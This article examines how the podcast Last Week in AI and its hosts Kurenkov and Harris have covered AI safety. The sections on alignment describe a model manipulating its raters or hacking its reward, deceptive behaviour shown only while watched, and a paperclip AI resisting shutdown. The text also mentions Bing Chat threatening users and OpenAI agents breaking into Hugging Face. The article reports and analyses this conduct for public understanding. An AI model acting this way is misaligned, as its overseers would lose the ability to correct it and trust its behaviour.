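# How the podcast Last Week in AI has covered AI safety and risk

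## The podcast, its hosts and its safety segment

*Last Week in AI* is a weekly AI news podcast. Its regular hosts are Andrey Kurenkov, an AI researcher who trained in robotics at Stanford and went to work at a startup, and Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. They spend one to two hours on the week's stories, with fixed segments on new products, business, open models, research, policy and art. They discuss the dangers of AI mostly in the Policy & Safety segment, which also covers a good deal of ordinary law and politics. The latest episode that could be found in early December 2026 is #256. Kurenkov and Harris recorded it on 3 September, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Last Week in AI (2026) promised to cover that release in the next episode.

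*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A coding agent that passes its tests by tampering with them is misaligned even if it harms nobody. *Existential risk*, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People's views on these subjects can vary separately. Someone can expect AGI within a few years and think the existential risk is small, or work on alignment only because customers want software that follows instructions. This complicates the usual description of the show, in which Kurenkov is the sceptic and Harris is the one worried about catastrophe. A sceptic might doubt that AGI is close or doubt that it would be dangerous, and these doubts are largely unrelated.

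### From Skynet Today to Last Week in AI

In July 2024, Kurenkov described the show's history to Jon Krohn, who hosts a data science podcast, in SuperDataScience's *AGI Could Be Near* (2024). Around 2017, sensational AI stories began to annoy him. He recalled Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, treating the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of AGI. Kurenkov wanted a site that would "dehype AI" for general readers, and he jokingly named it Skynet Today, after the machine that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He worried that people would take the name to mean the opposite of what he intended.

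Skynet Today launched in April 2018. Its news digests became the *Last Week in AI* newsletter, which started that May, and the podcast followed in March 2020. Kurenkov's first co-host was Sharon Zhou, a friend who was doing a PhD at Stanford at the same time. The show seems to have had another title early on, since the directory TuneIn still lists Last Week in AI (2024) at a web address containing "Lets Talk AI". Skynet Today later stopped running articles and is now mainly the name of the publisher.

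For two and a half years the podcast drew one or two thousand listeners. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhou left because a startup was taking up her time, and Harris joined. The audience grew sharply at the start of 2023 without any advertising, and by mid-2024 it was about 20,000 an episode. So nearly all the safety coverage that reached a large audience dates from Harris's time on the show.

Kurenkov recalls Harris joining around the start of 2023, though the exact week is unclear. That would make Harris a regular by #116 in March, the month of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But the notes from that April to July name no hosts, and the earliest sign of Harris is an advertisement for his book in the notes to #119, published on 23 April as Last Week in AI's *Open Source GPTs, X.AI, Auto-GPT, China’s Censorship of AI* (2023). He was probably on #116, but the evidence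 for that is Kurenkov's memory.

The newsletter still exists and causes some confusion because it shares a name and a website with the podcast. The site has separate tabs for news, editorials and the podcast (Last Week in AI, 2026). A newsletter article isn't evidence of what anyone said on the podcast. In a note attached to #250, from June 2026, Kurenkov apologised to subscribers for putting the newsletter site on "a silent pause" when work overwhelmed him, and paused paid subscriptions. He and Harris had kept recording the podcast during that time. The podcast has always been a side project, and Kurenkov was still editing every episode himself in 2024, so a gap or late upload probably reflects his workload rather than a quiet week in AI.

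### The hosts

Kurenkov's doctorate, finished around 2023, was in robotics and reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward. He also co-founded *The Gradient*, a magazine written for people in the field. Before finishing his doctorate, he joined Astrocade, an Nvidia-backed startup that lets people make video games by describing them. He told Krohn that his job there is largely to break a player's request, such as a pink dragon that shoots fire, into pieces that different models can handle. He was still at the company in early 2026, according to a machine-made summary of Last Week in AI's *Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-codex, Seedance 2.0, GLM-5*.

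His background is as a builder, and his first publishing project set out to deflate claims about AGI. By the 2024 interview, however, he thought AGI might be only years away.

Harris has a background in physics. His book, *Quantum Physics Made Me Do It*, explains the subject for a general audience, and part of it discusses what quantum physics implies for AI and sentience. Gladstone AI, which Krohn calls "a policy company", has written a report on AI threats for the US State Department. Harris also discusses catastrophic risk outside the podcast. He was Krohn's guest in 2023 to talk about the dangers of GPT-4. He also appeared with the policy researcher Helen Toner on The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon*, which covered automated AI research, superhuman systems and the difficulty the US and China would have coordinating on oversight.

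All this gives Harris real knowledge of the subjects covered in Policy & Safety, and Kurenkov defers to him on them. Kurenkov told Krohn that when hardware or policy comes up, "I'll let him talk for five minutes typically". If that habit has held, Harris does a disproportionate share of the talking about safety.

It also gives him an interest, because a firm that advises governments on the dangers of AI has more work when governments think those dangers are serious. The connection is public. The show has listed a Gladstone address among its contact addresses since early 2024. Kurenkov has a stake too, though people mention it less. His employer builds on generative AI with Nvidia's money, and might not welcome public fear of the technology or government restrictions on it. These interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a reason to check what both say about regulation against someone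 who doesn't work in the industry.

### One episode, minute by minute

The running order of #256, which lasts 74 minutes, went like this:

| Segment | Starts at | Length | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening chat, preview, listener comments | 0:00 | 8½ min | |
| Tools & Apps | 8:30 | 15 min | New models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Applications & Business | 23:49 | 5½ min | Nvidia's growth forecast, OpenAI's advertising revenue |
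| Projects & Open Source | 29:17 | 9½ min | Two Chinese open models, benchmarks for AI agents |
| Policy & Safety | 38:50 | 32½ min | See below |
| Synthetic Media & Art | 1:11:17 | 3 min | Instagram's crackdown on AI accounts posing as people |

Policy & Safety took 44% of the programme. Its longest item, at almost 14 minutes, gave new details of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It then covered a court ruling that the Trump administration had illegally blacklisted Anthropic (five and a half minutes), the US government's support for OpenAI in a copyright case (five), and a piece headed "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (seven). Two more stories got under a minute each: a call by over 100 companies for defences against rogue AI, and tougher EU regulation of ChatGPT.

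The hosts spent about 21 of the 32 minutes on AI systems out of control and what to do about them, and 11 on law and politics. The segment did not include an earlier discussion that a listener interested in safety would surely count. In Tools & Apps, the hosts had spent almost nine minutes on OpenAI's forthcoming model, which the company rated as having "critical" hacking ability and whose design makes its reasoning harder for people to monitor.

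One episode proves little about the rest. Four weeks earlier, in #254, Last Week in AI (2026) had moved Policy & Safety to the front of the show and kept it going for 74 minutes out of 118. In #246, in May, it got ten minutes out of 93, close to the end. Subtracting start times in the same way, for Last Week in AI's 2023 notes, those from early 2024, and the runs from March 2026 and April and May 2026, gives a longer view:

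| Episodes | When | Average length of Policy & Safety | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| #121–#129 | May–July 2023 | 19 min | 16–25 min |
| #156–#163 | February–April 2024 | 17 min | 6–24 min |
| #237–#239 | March 2026 | 32 min | 26–38 min |
| #242–#246 | April–May 2026 | 18 min | 10–30 min |
| #252–#256 | July–September 2026 | 38 min | 16–74 min |

The averages don't rise steadily. The spring 2026 average is similar to that of 2023, and the summer figure is due in large part to the Hugging Face break-in and the similar incidents at other developers that surfaced after it. The averages are rough because the samples are small and the show's length varies from week to week, but they don't suggest that the hosts have simply become more and more preoccupied with safety.

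The safety segment usually comes late in the programme, often more than an hour in. Krohn asked, in effect, why the show doesn't open with the week's biggest story, whatever its segment. Kurenkov replied that he assumes different listeners come for different subjects. So the late slot is mostly habit, but people who stop listening after an hour have probably missed the safety news.

### How "safety" got into the name

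In the spring of 2023, the segment was called "Policy & Societal Impacts" in #116 and #118, and "Policy & Safety & Societal Impacts" in #119 (23 April). The notes for #120 have no segment labels. The segment became "Policy & Safety" in #121 (7 May) and has kept that name.

The notes contain no explanation for the name change, so they don't support linking it to the big public warnings about AI that season. The hosts also renamed the closing segment twice within three episodes that May, from "Art & Fun Stuff" to "AI-Generated Media & Art" to "Synthetic Media & Art".

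The segment's contents changed less cleanly than its label. #119 had already covered catastrophic risk, through a survey in which a third of researchers thought AI could lead to a "nuclear-level" disaster. The segment also continued to cover societal impacts after those words were dropped from its name. In #127, that June, Policy & Safety opened with writers who had lost their jobs to ChatGPT, then moved through newsrooms, a Japanese city's trial of the chatbot, a libel suit, and lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT made up. It ran for 20 minutes and included no alignment research. That week's alignment paper, on nudging a language model towards truthful answers, got four minutes in Research & Advancements.

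The podcast continued to file some alignment work under research, including a paper in #237, in March 2026, on how reward-seeking emerges in training. Measuring safety coverage by the length of the Policy & Safety segment would therefore count some copyright law as safety and miss some alignment work.

### What the notes can prove

Show notes are good evidence of which stories the hosts covered, where they placed them in the episode, and roughly how long they spent on each, but they don't show what either host thought. The notes for an episode that spends 14 minutes on a rogue AI system would look the same whether the hosts were alarmed or scoffed at the story.

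The episode notes aren't always accurate or complete. Advertisements inserted after editing can shift the listed times by a couple of minutes. The list for #256 on the show's website leaves out two stories that appear in the podcast feed, including the call for defences against rogue AI. Episode numbers also don't match the number of episodes. In September 2026 the feed held 296 entries, though the numbering had reached 256, and the text under #119 describes it as the 118th. The prose summaries seem to come from speech recognition, since the one for #237 gives Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as "Natron Free Super".

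Evidence of the hosts' opinions has to come from a recording, a transcript or an interview. Most of the transcripts are machine-made, and they also get names wrong. Even the SuperDataScience transcript, which is better than most, renders Kurenkov's doctoral adviser Silvio Savarese as "Sylvia Subrese". A misheard name is harmless, but a misheard "can" or "can't" would reverse a host's position, so only passages with a clear meaning are worth quoting.

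Kurenkov and Harris have not hosted every episode together. Krohn has co-hosted a couple of times. Gavin Purcell, of the podcast *AI for Humans*, was guest host on #168 in May 2024, an episode with OpenAI's safety researchers in its title. Zhou returned for #201 in March 2025, for which Last Week in AI (2025) credited only Kurenkov and her. Michelle Lee replaced Harris on #226 that November, according to Last Week in AI (2025). Episodes without Harris still count as coverage, but they can't show how he and Kurenkov differ.

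## The 2023 warnings and the hosts' debate on existential risk

In the spring of 2023, two short public documents put the danger of AI in the news worldwide. The first was an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Akhil (2023) told the institute's subscribers in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* that society needed time to adapt, and listed measures to put in place before labs trained larger models, such as AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

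The second warning, a single sentence, came out on 30 May, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* quotes it in full. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no remedies. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They didn't necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it, as the Columbia Journalism Review explained.

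### What the show covered that spring

The podcast covered the letter straight away, giving it a full slot in the policy segment of episode #116, Last Week in AI's *ChatGPT plugins, AI hardware, petition to pause AI, Trump deepfakes* (2023), released on 31 March. The quick items that followed included a story headlined "In San Francisco, some people wonder when A.I. will kill us all". Harris was almost certainly a regular by then. In a 7 April interview, SuperDataScience's *GPT-4* (2023), he told Jon Krohn that he was already co-hosting the show.

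About two weeks later, #118 covered a far more drastic demand and the standard objection to any pause. The policy segment opened with a story that Last Week in AI listed as "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI". The expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been warning about AI for about two decades. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, with air strikes on rogue data centres as the last resort, so the headline is a bit unfair to him. The quick items included a warning from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that a pause would "simply benefit China". His objection is strongest against a pause that only American labs would observe, and Yudkowsky's proposal was so severe partly because it had to bind everyone.

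The episode with the most material on catastrophe was #121, *Top researcher leaves Google, trademarking "GPT", Stability AI's new models* (7 May 2023). The hosts spent nearly eight minutes on Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who had left Google and begun warning about the technology. They filed that story under Applications & Business. Later, in Policy & Safety, they spent six minutes on a paper called "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" and four on Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who put the chance of AI ending in "catastrophe" at 50%.

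The extinction statement got much less time. The hosts discussed it for about three minutes in #125, on 6 June, from 1:26:20 to 1:29:30 according to the notes in Last Week in AI's *Nvidia tools for game devs, TikTok's Tako, PandaGPT and Gorilla*. That's about half the time they gave to AI-designed video game characters in the same episode. A less complete copy of the notes, Last Week in AI's *Nvidia tools for game devs, TikTok's Tako, PandaGPT and Gorilla, Voyager* (2023), omits the statement along with the other quick items at the end of the policy segment. Just before discussing the statement, the hosts spent a couple of minutes on an essay about how rogue AI systems might arise, by Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. The newsletter, however, led with the statement that day, in Last Week in AI's *AI leaders warn against 'risk of extinction', America's 2024 election and AI* (2023).

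The hosts had little to discuss in a single sentence with no proposals, so spending only three minutes on it wasn't necessarily dismissive. By the end of the summer, they had spent more than two hours on existential risk.

### The special episode of August 2023

On 29 August 2023 they released an episode with no news in it at all, Last Week in AI's *AI and Existential Risk* (2023). It runs for 2 hours and 16 minutes:

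| Topic | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and overview | 0:00 | 10½ min |
| Definitions of terms | 10:22 | 25 min |
| X-risk scenarios | 35:25 | 5½ min |
| Pathways to extinction | 41:00 | 12 min |
| Relevant assumptions | 52:48 | 6 min |
| The hosts' positions | 58:45 | 9½ min |
| General debate | 1:08:10 | 23 min |
| Positive and negative transfer | 1:31:25 | 6 min |
| X-risk within five years | 1:37:40 | 9 min |
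| Whether people can control an AGI | 1:46:50 | 8½ min |
| "AI Safety Aesthetics" | 1:55:22 | 5½ min |
| Recap | 2:00:53 | 1½ min |
| Outer and inner alignment | 2:02:20 | 4½ min |
| AI safety and policy today | 2:06:45 | 9 min |
| Closing | 2:15:35 | 1 min |

Kurenkov and Harris talked for almost an hour before stating their positions, and spent nearly half of that time on definitions. The definitions mattered because Christiano's "catastrophe", the statement's "extinction" and the looser "existential risk" are different outcomes, and people can seem to disagree about probabilities when they have different events in mind. The hosts then argued for about 47 minutes, up to the end of the item on controlling an AGI. The item on "transfer" was probably about how general AI systems can become, since the term usually means in machine learning that training on one task helps or hurts a system at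 another.

Nobody seems to have published a transcript, so it's unclear who argued what. Almost a year after the debate, Krohn, a listener and friend of both men, told Kurenkov on SuperDataScience that it had gone into more "granular detail" than anything he had heard before or since. He also recalled that the two had different perspectives, with Kurenkov "generally optimistic" about AGI.

The notes also link to eight readings. "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI", "Clarifying AI X-risk" and "Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence" appear from their titles to sort dangers into kinds. The list also includes the alignment paper from #121 and "AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment". Although the episode was billed as a discussion, none of the readings looks like a sceptic's rebuttal. Kurenkov may have argued that side himself.

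### Outer and inner alignment

The distinction between *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*, which got four and a half minutes near the end of the debate, had taken up much of Harris's April interview with SuperDataScience. He described outer alignment as finding a goal that would still be safe if an AI system pursued it extremely well, and inner alignment as getting the system to pursue that goal rather than a different one it might have picked up in training.

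Harris illustrated the first problem with OpenAI's training of GPT-4. The model first learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Then people rated its answers, and further training pushed it towards answers that got good ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developers want helpful answers, but the training rewards approval. For a weak model the two go together fairly well. Harris imagined a much stronger successor that understood that its ratings came from people clicking at keyboards. Manipulating those people, or hacking the computer that counted their votes, might then work better than writing good answers. The model would still be doing exactly what its training rewarded, so the mistake would lie in the choice of reward.

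He explained inner alignment using human evolution as an example. Evolution has always selected people for reproducing. If reproduction were their goal, he said, men would be queuing outside sperm banks. Instead, people care about art and conversation, and they invented contraception. By analogy, a developer could reward exactly the right behaviour and still end up with a system that pursues a different goal.

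The worst case is *deceptive* inner alignment, in which a system with its own goal realises that its developers will switch it off if they discover that goal, so it behaves perfectly while they are watching. Good results in safety tests would then stop being evidence of safety, since a deceptive system would get them too.

The evolutionary analogy is limited because evolution couldn't inspect a brain and correct it halfway through, whereas developers have a complete record of the numbers inside a model. Krohn raised this with Harris, who replied that researchers were still far from understanding what the numbers mean. Harris considered interpretability, the attempt to read a model's plans and knowledge from its internal workings, the most promising approach to inner alignment. But he thought it could reveal problems but not fix them, and worried that a clever enough system might fool the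 people reading it.

He was more hopeful about the outer problem because of Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. One model writes an answer, a second criticises and rewrites it to follow a written set of principles, and the developers retrain the first model on the improved version. This removes people from the slowest part of the process. Harris called it one of the "better pieces of alignment related news" of the previous two years. The method doesn't settle whether the principles are right or whether the model has really adopted them.

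The two problems can be hard to tell apart. In April 2022, in SuperDataScience's *AGI*, Harris had described an image classifier that was supposed to recognise cows but learned to recognise green pasture, because the cows in its training pictures were standing in it. He presented this as a system gaming its target. But the labels on those pictures were correct, and the classifier still learned the wrong feature from them, which sounds more like the inner problem.

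### Why Harris is worried

That 2022 interview, from before he joined the show, is also the fullest statement of Harris's case. He began with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text but which could also translate, write code and do simple arithmetic. Harris concluded that models become more general as they get bigger, and estimated that they were growing tenfold every year. He put GPT-3 at about 2% of the scale of the human brain. When Krohn challenged the figure, he revised it to 0.2%, then remarked that at tenfold a year the correction delayed the problem by only 12 months.

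Next, he argued that an AI as capable as a person could do AI research as well as a person. He expected that systems far more capable than people would follow almost at once, perhaps just from more spending on computing power.

Harris argued that almost any goal, if such a system pursues it hard enough, leads to the same few *instrumental goals*, which are useful for achieving almost anything else. He illustrated this with a well-known thought experiment about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. Even if nobody gives it any malice, the AI resists being switched off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. It also seeks more computing power and more iron, including the iron in human blood.

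The last step is the most contestable, because it assumes a system that chases one target without limit. A text predictor like GPT-3 didn't obviously do that, and more computing power wouldn't necessarily make it do so. Harris knew that people disputed this step. He had interviewed two prominent sceptics, the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, on his previous podcast, and he told Krohn's listeners to hear them out, though they hadn't convinced him.

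He also said that even a 1% risk would be big enough to deserve serious thought and new institutions. This seems right as an argument for the research and international meetings he was asking for. It is a weaker argument for a long halt to AI, which would have major downsides, including the loss of benefits Harris himself thought AGI could bring. He told Krohn that AGI "literally solves all our problems", provided people can specify what they want, and that it may be the only dependable protection against other disasters such as engineered viruses.

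Harris had also anticipated Schmidt's objection. He said that a government warned about another country's AI tends to conclude that it should race harder, while the alignment problem stays unsolved. He preferred to start with dangers that Washington, Moscow and Beijing all want to prevent, such as a lone criminal using AI for mass fraud, and build institutions that could later deal with larger ones. He sold his work in a similar order. He couldn't open a conversation with a minister by talking about paperclip-maximising AI, so he began with misuse, moved on to accidents and ended with alignment. Governments and companies would pay for the work on misuse, and that money would subsidise alignment research. Misuse may therefore be the easiest of his worries to sell, which matters when interpreting his public comments about it. On Last Week in AI #165, *Sora challenger, Astribot's S1, Med-Gemini,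 Refusal in LLMs*, he introduced his work as covering everything from "weaponization of AI to loss of control".

His AGI timelines seem to have shortened. In 2022 he described predictions of AGI within three years as "on the alarmist side" and within ten years as mainstream. By April 2023, after GPT-4, he described AGI as "potentially" around the corner, and said researchers could use another 20 years to work on inner alignment but might well not get them.

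Harris's own probability estimate is harder to find. The 1% in his argument and the 10% he also mentioned were illustrations. The specific figure comes from Kurenkov, who disagrees with Harris and was paraphrasing him. Kurenkov told SuperDataScience in July 2024 that people like Harris believed there was a 20% chance of AI killing half of humanity within three years. That would leave four billion people alive, so it would not be extinction, and it would count as existential only if they could not recover.

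Harris sometimes brings up catastrophic risk when the story doesn't require it. He does so twice in the first half hour or so of #146, Last Week in AI's *ChatGPT's 1 year anniversary, DeepMind GNoME, Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* (2023), from December of that year. When Kurenkov went through an article on ChatGPT's first year, Harris said the one thing missing was the testimony to Congress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about existential and catastrophic risks. Later, Kurenkov described how big companies had bid for Hinton and his students in 2012, and Harris added that Hinton had since come to worry about catastrophe and perhaps to regret some of the work. These brief remarks from one episode are limited evidence, but they fit how he is usually seen.

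Harris can also be careful with an alarming story. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, threatened users who had written about ways to attack it. Harris told Krohn that this looked uncomfortably like the self-protective behaviour that theorists had predicted, but said that he and other outsiders lacked the data to know whether it was. He asked for a public investigation.

### Where Kurenkov changed his mind

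Kurenkov made his clearest statements in the summer of 2024. In June a listener left a three-star review asking for less "AI doom", and he read it out at the start of #170, Last Week in AI's *new Sora rival, OpenAI robotics, understanding GPT4, AGI by 2027?* (2024). He didn't think the show went into doom that much. He conceded that the hosts talked about alignment a lot, but said "alignment and safety are things that everyone should care about", including people without "an X risk kind of mindset".

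It's a fair defence of much of what the show covers, and it lets the two hosts discuss safety together without first agreeing on how much danger humanity is in.

A month later Kurenkov told Krohn that he had recently changed his mind about AGI. He used to think it might be soon or decades away. Now, he said, "I could easily see it happening in two or three years", which would mean between mid-2026 and mid-2027. He pointed to the billions of dollars and the number of talented people going into AI, and to progress on systems that can act independently and handle images and sound as well as text. He no longer thought a plateau was likely, but he hadn't ruled one out. GPT-4 was more than a year old and its rivals were all at about its level, and he mentioned air travel as a technology that had improved quickly and then levelled off.

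He dated the switch to "just a couple months ago", which was well after the August 2023 debate, so what he told Krohn is a poor guide to what he argued in it. The switch had plainly shaken him, and he compared it to living with the knowledge that a meteor is on its way.

Kurenkov was still less afraid than Harris. He thought AI would make some things better and some worse, and that technology had mostly improved life in the long run. He gave no probability of catastrophe. He said "we do need those people" about those working to prevent one, though he didn't entirely share their level of concern. By 2024 he was no longer sceptical that AGI was close, and the hosts' remaining disagreement was about how dangerous it would be. Both wanted serious work on preventing a disaster and could imagine AGI turning out very well. Neither liked to be gloomy about the subject, and Harris had told Krohn in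 2023 that people need "some psychological uplift" and that a sense of humour about it matters.

The remaining difference may be about how far history is a guide. Kurenkov took reassurance from the industrial revolution, which put people out of work but later made their descendants richer, and from the Cold War, which ended without a nuclear war. Harris's paperclip argument is a reason to distrust such comparisons, because an AI, unlike a steam engine, might try to stop people from turning it off. Krohn pointed out that if people spend heavily on preventing an AI disaster and none happens, both the worriers and the optimists will say they were right. Kurenkov replied that humanity had got nuclear weapons right, after decades of fear. That example is awkward for an optimist, because the fear may have helped prevent a war.

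## The OpenAI board crisis and the disputes that followed

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and explained only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It had the power to do this because OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a business. The board was supposed to be a check on management, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were gone.

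Kurenkov and Harris first covered the story on the Monday, while Altman was still out. They opened Last Week in AI's *#143* (2023) with about nine minutes on it, in the Applications & Business section. In Policy & Safety, which came almost 40 minutes later, they spent four and a half minutes on President Biden's executive order on AI and two on a testing agreement from the UK's AI summit. By the Friday, Altman was back, and they opened *#144* (2023) with 18 and a half minutes on his return, again as business news. They also discussed the executive order for another ten minutes. Over the two episodes, they spent nearly 28 minutes on the fight for control of OpenAI and about 15 on the order.

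The hosts seem to put news about who works at or runs a company in the business segment, whatever the reason behind it. They had filed Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google there, and in #144 they did the same with Meta's decision to disband its Responsible AI team. Covering the firing as business news therefore doesn't mean they thought it had nothing to do with safety.

### Why the board did it

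On the same day as #143, the newsletter that shares the podcast's name said that Altman's removal followed "a series of disagreements over the safety and commercialization of AI", and that he had reportedly clashed with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in particular. Much of the press gave the same explanation that weekend, though the board itself had not. Within days, press reports also linked the firing to Q*, an OpenAI research project that had supposedly alarmed some of the staff. Q* came first in the title of #145.

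Neither theory has held up well. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. The lawyers ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The podcast covered that month's board news in episode *#159*, with a guest called Daniel in Harris's place.

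The review deserves some caution, since OpenAI released only a summary and the lawyers worked for the board that had replaced the one they were judging. The former directors gave a harsher account. Helen Toner, who had lost her seat, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Two years later, former directors also criticised Altman's honesty and integrity in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

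The newsletter was about half right. Safety played a part, because it was one of the subjects on which the directors felt they couldn't get a straight answer. But their main complaint was about the chief executive's honesty, as the board had said on the first day. A board can fire a chief executive it doesn't trust without wanting to slow down AI research.

### Musk's lawsuit

The directors were in court because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for betraying its non-profit purpose. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor to his own AI company. According to issue *#340* of the Last Week in AI newsletter, Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages and testified over three days of the trial's first week. Fortune (2026) described the legal question as whether the founders' early exchanges with Musk had created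 a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had breached it by restructuring OpenAI so that the non-profit board no longer had sole control of the business. Musk also accused them of enriching themselves unjustly.

The podcast covered the trial in three episodes in May 2026, each time in its Applications & Business section. The hosts spent ten and a half minutes on it in #244, seven and a half in #245 and six in #246. The Center for AI Safety (2026), by contrast, treated it as a safety story and made it one of three subjects in an edition of its newsletter. There's a good case for doing so, because if a company can drop the promises in its charter once it becomes valuable enough, similar promises from other AI developers are less reliable.

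The trial didn't settle this. After three weeks of evidence, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge dismissed the case the same day, and Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS. In the notes to #246, Last Week in AI (2026) correctly attributed Musk's defeat to the statute of limitations, rather than presenting it as a vindication of OpenAI.

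Last Week in AI's *#245* (2026) was out of date when it was released, which is a risk for any weekly podcast, especially when it covers a trial. The hosts recorded the episode on 13 May, and it came out on 18 May, the day of the verdict. They had chosen to cover an article from The Verge suggesting that Altman was doing well on the stand but might lose anyway.

### "Situational Awareness"

OpenAI's next crisis came in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, resigned. The team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In episode #168, Kurenkov and Gavin Purcell, who was standing in for Harris, spent almost eight minutes on how Altman and Brockman defended themselves. The podcast listed this story, too, under Applications & Business.

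Harris returned for Last Week in AI's *#170* (2024), released on 9 June, in which the Policy & Safety section opened with two more stories about former OpenAI staff. The first was about "Situational Awareness", an essay of about 160 pages by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking. He predicted AGI by around 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and wanted the US to guard its AI labs like military sites and stay ahead of China.

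When Kurenkov asked for his view of the essay, Harris began with Aschenbrenner's firing. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him mostly for complaining about its poor security, and Harris found this credible "based on what I know". Harris's firm, Gladstone AI, had investigated security at the leading labs, and he said the labs had "deep and profound problems" and could not keep out hackers working for a foreign state. He thought it very likely that someone had already stolen important secrets.

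Harris was as worried about the theft of ideas as about the theft of finished models. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power. By his figures, a rival who stole the right algorithms could do for $100 billion what would otherwise take a trillion. Yet he said researchers discussed these ideas in coffee shops and at parties. He called the essay "one of the most cogent, sober minded assessments" he had read of the situation. He thought there were "little bits you could quibble with", but that the overall picture had a good chance of being accurate.

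Kurenkov read out part of the introduction, which he called "pretty dramatic". In it, Aschenbrenner says that the US will be in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party if it is lucky, and in a war if it is not. Kurenkov described the whole thing as a "very opinionated, long document predicting the future", but said it was worth a look because it fairly represented what many people in AI safety and at OpenAI believed.

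Harris and Kurenkov were mostly answering different questions in this exchange. Harris was judging whether the essay was true, while Kurenkov, who had read less of it, was telling listeners what it was like and whose opinions it represented. Kurenkov never said that Aschenbrenner was wrong about 2027, and a month later he told Jon Krohn that AGI in two or three years seemed quite possible to him. If he disagreed with Harris here, it was probably over the tone and how much weight to put on a war with China.

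Neither host discussed the case against the forecast. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner got his date by extending recent growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so anything that interrupted that growth would push the date back. One possible interruption was a US shortage of electricity for data centres, which Harris had raised earlier in the episode while discussing a deal between Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi company. He said the US should deregulate nuclear and gas power so that nobody had to build data centres in the Gulf, but he treated the shortage as a problem to fix rather than a reason to doubt the date.

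### The "Right to Warn" letter

The second story was an open letter from current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI. Kurenkov went through their four requests to AI companies:

- no agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company;
- an anonymous way to report concerns about risk;
- a culture that tolerates open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who make risk-related information public.

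He pointed out that the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign had prompted the requests. Listeners had been hearing about those agreements for weeks. He also noted that six of those who signed the requests were anonymous, including all who still worked at OpenAI.

Harris quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and the group's most prominent member, who had accused the company of racing recklessly to be first to AGI. Harris said this was "absolutely consistent with what we heard in our investigation". His firm had spoken to dozens of whistleblowers and worried researchers, some of whom had feared that their employers would retaliate against them for talking. He then read out OpenAI's reply, in which the company said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate". He mocked the reply as the sort of thing a politician would say.

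In March, three days before Gladstone published its report, OpenAI had announced an internal hotline for whistleblowers. The signatories went to the *New York Times* instead, and Harris took this as a sign of how little they trusted the hotline. His argument is only partly convincing, because several of them had already left OpenAI and an internal hotline isn't much use to former employees. The current employees are better evidence for his point, since they could have used the hotline and chose to sign a public letter anonymously.

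Harris finished by saying that the people who knew most about safety at the labs were the most concerned. He may be right, but dozens of interviews with worried people can't establish it, because staff who think everything is fine have little reason to contact a firm investigating the dangers. However, OpenAI's exit agreements gave unhappy people a reason to keep quiet, so the silence of the rest doesn't prove they were content.

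### A host's own report as news

The investigation that Harris kept mentioning was for the US State Department. In November 2022, the department commissioned a study of AI risk from Gladstone, then a year-old firm, which has had a staff of four, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm interviewed more than 200 people working in and around AI and released its report, "Defense in Depth", on 11 March 2024. The government paid for the work but did not endorse the conclusions.

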